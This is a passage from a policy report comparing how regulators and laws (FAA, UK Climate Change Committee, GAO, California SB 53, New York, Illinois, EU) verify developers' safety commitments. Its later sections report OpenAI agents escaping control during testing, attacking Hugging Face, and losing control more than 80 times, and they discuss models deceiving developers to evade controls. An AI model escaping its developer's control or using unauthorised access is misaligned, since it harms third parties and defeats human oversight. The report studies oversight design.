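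### Changes since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The agency must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects. The law protects these employees' right to speak directly to FAA staff and bars managers from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and can face penalties for hiding safety-critical information.

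A group of experts reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its team of employees acting for the FAA, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them. Managers could still retaliate by influencing these employees' pay and their ranking for layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. That failure was in manufacturing rather than design approval, but it suggests that new reporting lines had not fixed Boeing's quality problems.

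In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it returned part of that job, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's team issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If the inspectors regularly found more faults in their weeks than Boeing found in its own, the FAA would have good evidence that Boeing was missing some.

Evaluators from METR and Accenture who work inside Anthropic are more independent than Boeing's employees were, because Anthropic does not set their salaries or decide whether to lay them off. But unlike Boeing's employees, they have no regulator to report to. A developer's own safety staff have no regulator to report to either, and the developer sets their salaries and can lay them off.

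### The Climate Change Committee

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 lets the government set carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's emissions over five years. The Climate Change Committee, an independent public body, advises on the limits and reports to Parliament every year on whether the government is on course to meet them. The Committee can't fine anyone or block a policy, but the government must reply to its reports, as it did in October 2025 with *Government response to the Climate Change Committee*.

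The Climate Change Committee tracks past emissions and also judges how likely each part of the government's plan is to deliver the promised cuts. Before calling a plan credible, it generally looks for funding, a clear timetable and whatever else the plan needs to work, or for strong evidence that change is already happening. The table shows the Committee's latest assessment of the cuts needed for a 2030 target, taken from its *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

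| Committee's verdict | Share of the cuts needed by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Credible plans | 44% |
| Some risks | 15% |
| Significant risks | 19% |
| Insufficient plans | 4% |
| Not covered by the government's plan | 17% |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. The government says it is committed to the target of cutting emissions to 68% below their 1990 level, but its own plan would achieve only 65%. The Committee thinks the credible and fairly safe parts of the plan would achieve about 60%. A reviewer who checked only whether departments were following the plan would miss the difference between the plan's 65% and the target of 68%.

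The Committee can warn of problems four years before the deadline because it assesses the plan as well as the results. It also checks whether earlier promises survive when a plan is rewritten. When the government published a new plan in October 2025, the Committee compared it with the previous government's version and reported two changes that a reader could not have found from the new plan alone: emissions from buildings and road transport would now fall more slowly, and the goal for installing heat pumps was well below the old one.

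### Whether the reports change policy

In 2025 the Committee made 43 priority recommendations to the UK government. A year later it found good progress on eight and moderate progress on 13, together 49% of the total. It found some progress, but not enough, on 17 and no progress on four. It was too early to judge the remaining one.

The Committee can't take credit for all 21 successes, since ministers might have acted anyway in some cases. Its influence is clearest where the government adopts its figures, as when ministers proposed a limit for the seventh carbon budget in line with its advice. In other areas ministers have gone against its advice. For example, the Committee asked for a comprehensive programme to replace fossil-fuel heating in public buildings, but the government is ending the main scheme that paid for such replacements.

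Results also differ among the governments the Committee assesses. It found good or moderate progress on 12 of 16 recommendations in Wales but only 4 of 18 in Northern Ireland. The recommendations were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a verifier's influence seems to depend a lot on whether the government already wants to act.

A government can also respond to bad news by changing the target. In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee warned that Scotland could no longer credibly meet its 2030 goal, and Scottish ministers dropped the goal the next month. A law passed later that year replaced Scotland's annual targets with five-year budgets, which the *CCC Mitigation Monitoring Framework* describes as in line with the Committee's advice. Five-year budgets make sense because a cold winter can push up one year's emissions, but they also mean Scotland can go longer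 before it formally misses a target.

The courts can sometimes compel ministers to act when the Committee cannot. In May 2024, after campaign groups sued, the High Court ruled the previous government's climate plan unlawful, partly because the minister had assumed, without enough information about the risks, that every policy would deliver in full. Ministers had to write a new, lawful plan, which became the October 2025 plan, but the court did not require it to be ambitious.

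The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a better follow-up rate. It keeps a public list of its recommendations, and an agency must tell Congress within 180 days what it will do about each one. GAO has usually measured the share of recommendations that agencies have carried out after four years, which it reported as 70% in November 2024. The news site Legis1 gives a figure of 77% by January 2026, but for recommendations issued five years earlier, so the two figures aren't evidence that agencies have improved.

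GAO has a similar record with its recommendations on wasteful overlap between programmes. By March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully carried out 72% of the 2,148 recommendations made since 2011 and partly carried out 5%, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*.

GAO can't force an agency to act either, but it works for Congress, which controls agencies' budgets, and it keeps following up on its recommendations. Those recommendations may also be easier to carry out than the Climate Change Committee's, since fixing an accounting procedure is simpler than replacing millions of gas boilers. Even so, agencies can go long periods without acting on them. Legis1 reports that NASA made no progress in a year on four priority recommendations, some of them about cybersecurity.

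Four years is far too long for AI. Under GAO's measure, a company could take until 2030 to fix a weakness found in 2026 and still count as a success.

### More inspections in Gujarat

Regulators often respond to slippage by promising more inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who also tested new rules for pollution auditors in Gujarat, tested this response in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, so its staff could not choose which of these plants to visit more often.

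An earlier version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, and the plants' compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that inspectors already had a fair idea of which plants to inspect. When free to choose, they visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those they expected to pollute most ten times. The random visits mostly turned up smaller violations, which the regulator rarely penalized heavily. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

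Regulators still need good data as well as instinct. The same study found that the regulator had poor information about how much plants polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Random checks can supply some of the missing information because they reach plants nobody suspects. They also worked well for re-checking auditors' readings in the earlier experiment, where the aim was to make lying risky rather than to find the dirtiest plants.

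An AI regulator would have only a dozen or so developers to watch, so it could visit them all, but it would need to choose which of their commitments to check. It might spend most of its time on the few whose failure could be disastrous, such as controls on who can copy a model's weights, and check a small random sample of the rest. The number of completed visits would be a poor measure of its work.

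### Adapting public tracking to AI

The FDA and the Climate Change Committee are good at noticing late work because both keep a record of earlier promises. A public body could do this for AI developers at little cost. The body would need each company's original dates, a few intermediate milestones and a rule that only the verifier can mark a commitment as fulfilled. If the invented developer had to submit a design for its security upgrade by 31 March, a verifier could spot a delay in April instead of July.

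The body would have to work much faster than the FDA. If lapses happen at random times, a yearly report reveals them after about six months on average. By then, a developer that releases a major model every 110 days will have released one or two more. A monthly report would cut the average wait to about 15 days. Developers could also report a missed milestone within a few days, and confirm before each release that no safeguard the model needs is overdue.

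Even with frequent reports, a regulator would still rely on developers to tell the truth and to recognise which facts matter. Boeing's staff could have filed every form on time and still left the FAA unaware of how powerful MCAS had become. An AI regulator would therefore need to hear about important changes made to a model after a test, and developers' staff would need a protected way to contact it directly.

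AI plans will also need more revisions than a five-year drug trial does. A regulator could handle this with a label like the FDA's "released". If a new discovery makes a promised test pointless, the developer could ask the regulator to release it from the promise, and the regulator could publish the reason. The old promise would stay on the list, with its original deadline shown beside the deadline for any replacement test.

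The FDA has the most leverage over a company before it approves the company's drug. Once patients depend on the drug, withdrawing it can hurt them as well as the company, so the regulator may hesitate. In 2022, Congress made use of the FDA's leverage before approval by letting it require that confirmatory trials begin first. An AI regulator could similarly ask for a safeguard to be in place before release rather than accept a promise to add it later. Checks for dangers that arise inside the company would have to come even earlier. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them.

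## AI laws that divide planning from checking

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require large AI developers to write safety plans. None of the laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its release. The laws differ mainly in who checks whether the developer follows its plan. California relies on staff and outsiders to notice a breach, Illinois will require a yearly audit, and the European Commission can demand documents and test models itself.

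### How California makes a company's own promises binding

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It might do this by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

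The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, but the company only has to describe its approach to each. The law sets no thresholds itself, and a company that rarely used outside assessors could apparently satisfy that item by saying so.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks "its own frontier AI framework" commits a violation, which makes the framework's promises enforceable. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer's framework promises a security upgrade by 30 June. If the upgrade is unfinished on 1 July, the attorney general can sue without showing that the delay harmed anyone or that the upgrade was a good idea.

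Late and skipped work are the easiest breaches to prove. It is harder to prove that work was done in form only, because the attorney general would need evidence from inside the company. The law also bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law allows a company to rewrite its promises. If managers change the June date to "as soon as practicable" on 28 June, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but they don't need anyone's permission.

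### The incentive to promise less

A developer can avoid breaking its framework by keeping the promises in it vague. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance of missing the June date and, if it does, a 50% chance that the attorney general would discover the lapse and win the full $1 million penalty. Promising the June date then has an expected cost of $100,000, while promising to act "as soon as practicable" costs almost nothing.

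The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company covered, so the money alone gives companies little reason either to avoid precise promises or to keep them. A company's lawyers may worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit and the internal documents the company would have to hand over.

A company can also keep its most ambitious promises outside the document the law requires. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties alongside its Preparedness Framework. If a court decided that the law requires only the governance framework, the attorney general could not penalise OpenAI for breaking the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's dated goals raise a similar question, because they are in a roadmap that the company says contains no hard commitments. Companies can have innocent reasons for separate documents, such as being able to change research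 goals quickly, but a regulator would have to establish which promises are enforceable.

To limit vagueness, New York's law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. That would give officials grounds to object to a framework full of phrases like "as appropriate", but it would not require a company to include dates.

### What California can find out

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must review the incident reports, but the law gives it no right to enter a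 company or see the evidence behind a summary.

The law also protects employees who report problems, and they may be the state's best source of information. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has violated the law. A developer violates the law if it breaks its framework, so an engineer with that responsibility would be protected if she reported the late upgrade. If the company punished her and she showed that her report contributed to the decision, it would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

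The largest developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous complaints. They must send monthly updates to the person who complained and share complaints with directors every quarter, except with any director accused in the complaint.

These protections don't cover reports to journalists or to outside reviewers such as METR. Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI, says the company fired him over how he dealt with METR. OpenAI disputes his account, and other laws may protect him, but staff elsewhere could reasonably conclude that writing to the attorney general is safer than speaking openly to an auditor.

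The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". So far, the state has relied more on trust than on verification. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the report's warning that transparency alone is insufficient. The group argues that, without outside verification, California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases.

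Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026. They call the law a critical first step because it produces evidence for later policies. They still think California must strengthen the system of people and organisations able to assess models. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents and the state to prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. They leave the state to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first.

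The field is small. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. California could gain from hiring people like them, but it will often be regulating their former or future colleagues.

### New York's dedicated office

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares, an arrangement similar to the common pool that protected auditors' fees in Gujarat. The department has broad powers to make rules and enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*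 (2026).

In California, a developer that doesn't want to report on internal risks every three months can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state. In New York, it must request a different schedule, and the office must agree. AI developers rarely need an official's consent to change a safety deadline, and New York's requirement applies only to reports, not to the safeguards themselves.

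New York also gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical incident. The period can begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't extend the deadline by putting off a formal decision about what happened.

New York's RAISE Act does not require an audit, and its article on AI developers has no whistleblower section. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Because companies saw this cut before the law took effect, they have less reason to fear missing a deadline.

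### The Illinois audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an auditor every year starting in 2028. Their duty to have and follow a framework begins at the same time.

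The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but a developer can still replace an auditor who reports too many problems. In the earlier example of a reviewer's incentives, the threat of replacement accounted for $300,000 of the $350,000 that an honest report would cost the reviewer.

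The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the framework, the safety reports published with new models, and the rule against misleading statements. That section also requires the developer to follow its framework, so the auditor would have to report the unfinished security upgrade if the developer had committed in the framework to finish it by 30 June and the lapse was material. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. But the audit is still mainly a compliance review, so a developer that commits to little in its framework can pass easily. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the audit need not cover it.

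The act gives auditors access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. With this access, auditors should be able to find the late upgrade if they ask for access records rather than rely on a manager's statement.

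The report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law limits redactions to subjects such as trade secrets and security, and the developer must explain them where it can. But the officials who might bring a case do not automatically see what was removed, and the law gives them no simple way to request it. An auditor who disagreed with a redaction would have no formal way to raise the objection with the state.

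The act is weakest on follow-up. The auditor must describe material departures from the rules and can recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to accept them or set a deadline for making them. The next year's auditor may be the first to check whether anything has changed.

The public could also wait months to learn of a lapse. Suppose the developer misses a deadline on 30 June 2028, receives the audit report on 31 December and uses the full 30 days to publish it. The lapse becomes public 214 days after the deadline, and by then the company may have released one or two more major models. The law also requires the company to hire an auditor every year but doesn't set a date for the auditor to finish.

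California and Virginia are working out who should be allowed to audit AI developers. One California law has a state agency convene people to write standards for AI verifiers, and another creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licensing. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes all three measures. The group helped lawmakers with some of them and is enthusiastic about them. Of the three states in the title, only Illinois has required developers to hire an auditor.

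### The European code and the AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the act.

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI writes its own framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It normally also sends the Office a report on each new model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. European officials therefore receive more information than their counterparts in Illinois will. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, so it carries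 out both the substantive review and the compliance review itself.

The code also requires outside experts to test models. A developer can skip this testing if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is reasonable because there are so few evaluators, but it could also help a company that didn't look very hard. Like the government institutes, these evaluators test the model but don't check whether the company has kept its promises.

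Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, require safety measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, about a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

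As written, this is the strongest of the four arrangements, because one public body can both investigate a developer and impose a serious consequence. But the powers are only a few months old, and outsiders may not see the Office first use them, because it can request documents without announcing it.

### The four laws compared

Other governments are choosing similar requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with approaches abroad and finds that safety frameworks, publication and risk assessment appear repeatedly. Governments agree less about who should check the plans.

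| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Author | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who dates the safeguards | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, though the Commission can require safety measures |
| Verifier of the plan | No one assigned | No one assigned | Auditor hired by the developer | Developer, with the AI Office able to investigate |
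| What officials receive | Incident reports and risk summaries | The same, with faster incident reports | The same as New York, plus redacted audits | Unredacted frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

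### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early 2026, within weeks of California's SB 53 taking effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. The campaigners relied on OpenAI's own safety report and didn't need officials to uncover evidence. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

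Before 2026 the argument would probably have ended there, but under SB 53 the attorney general could ask a court to decide what the framework meant. An honest mistake might not be a complete defence, because the law's good-faith exception covers a company's statements about its compliance but not a failure to comply. However, The Midas Project can't sue for the penalty, so its complaint can lead to one only if the attorney general chooses to act. A court case would also take far longer than most AI models stay in use.

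A win for OpenAI could give other companies a reason to leave ambiguities in their risk plans, since ambiguity could protect them from penalties. If the attorney general wins, companies might instead be encouraged to define their terms or remove the requirement.

### The suits over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes the case as one about public danger and deceptive safety claims.

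OpenAI says it is working to address its models' misaligned behaviour and that the suit targets a problem facing "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The case is at its earliest stage, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The attorney general may rely on SB 53 within the unfair competition claim, since unfair competition law lets the state base a claim on a company's breach of another statute. The state is using the older laws to seek an injunction and an order to end the danger, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53's own penalty section provides at most a fine.

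SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also fits the attack poorly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI's agents did this. OpenAI may therefore not have been required to tell California within 15 days about the most severe known break-in by a developer's own agents.

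A clearer definition would have affected the timing. If the attack had counted and the period had begun on 5 July, when OpenAI's security response started, California's deadline would have been 20 July. New York's rule, which was not yet in force, would have set the deadline at 8 July. New York could have argued that OpenAI knew enough in late May, when its staff first noticed unauthorised internet use, though the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

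Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI made its own part in it public, so the state began with a case that had come to light without the help of any law. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An official who can demand answers may therefore learn about lapses that no outsider knew to look for. But Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. If that is right, a verifier who already has access would learn about such lapses faster than an official who has to rely on subpoenas.

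Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit law group has filed its own suit over the attack, arguing that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law". Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, so the group will need other grounds to win anything.

### Compulsory audits and voluntary ones

Critics of compulsory audits fear that the audits will turn into box-ticking. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits, which were widely distrusted, are a good example. They probably failed partly because the audited company picked and paid the auditor, as it also does in Illinois. Illinois auditors also need only say whether a developer has "substantially complied", so they could pass a developer that missed a deadline.

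Compulsory audits might also displace better reviews. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by questioning the company's reasoning, which a compliance audit need not do. A developer that has paid for the audit the law requires may see less point in inviting a second reviewer who asks harder questions. If California sets demanding formal conditions for its register, it could also keep small research groups out of auditing.

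Voluntary checks have a different weakness, because a developer can end them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its central promise in 2026 on its own authority, and the public can't tell whether its promised yearly review has taken place. The developers with the worst records are the least likely to volunteer. Illinois will make skipping the audit a violation and require companies to publish at least a redacted report, even if the findings embarrass them.

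Laws can also be weakened, as happened in New York. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and CSIS notes that the US government wants a federal framework that could replace the states' separate rules. A federal law might or might not keep the audits. Illinois has prepared for one that does by letting developers follow a federal standard instead of its own, but only if that standard requires equivalent audits.

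The risk of box-ticking is a better argument for improving the Illinois audit than for leaving audits voluntary. A law can at least require a review every year, and developers can still invite deeper ones. Without any new science, the state could assign the auditors, receive their full reports directly and require a date for fixing each problem.

Voluntary practice will also shape the compulsory audits. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety has few of either. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, a year after the companies in the White House accord are supposed to have hired auditors of their own. Whatever those auditors accept as evidence in 2027 could become accepted practice for the Illinois audits. If they settle for policies and signed statements, a developer could easily argue in 2028 that the law requires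 nothing more.
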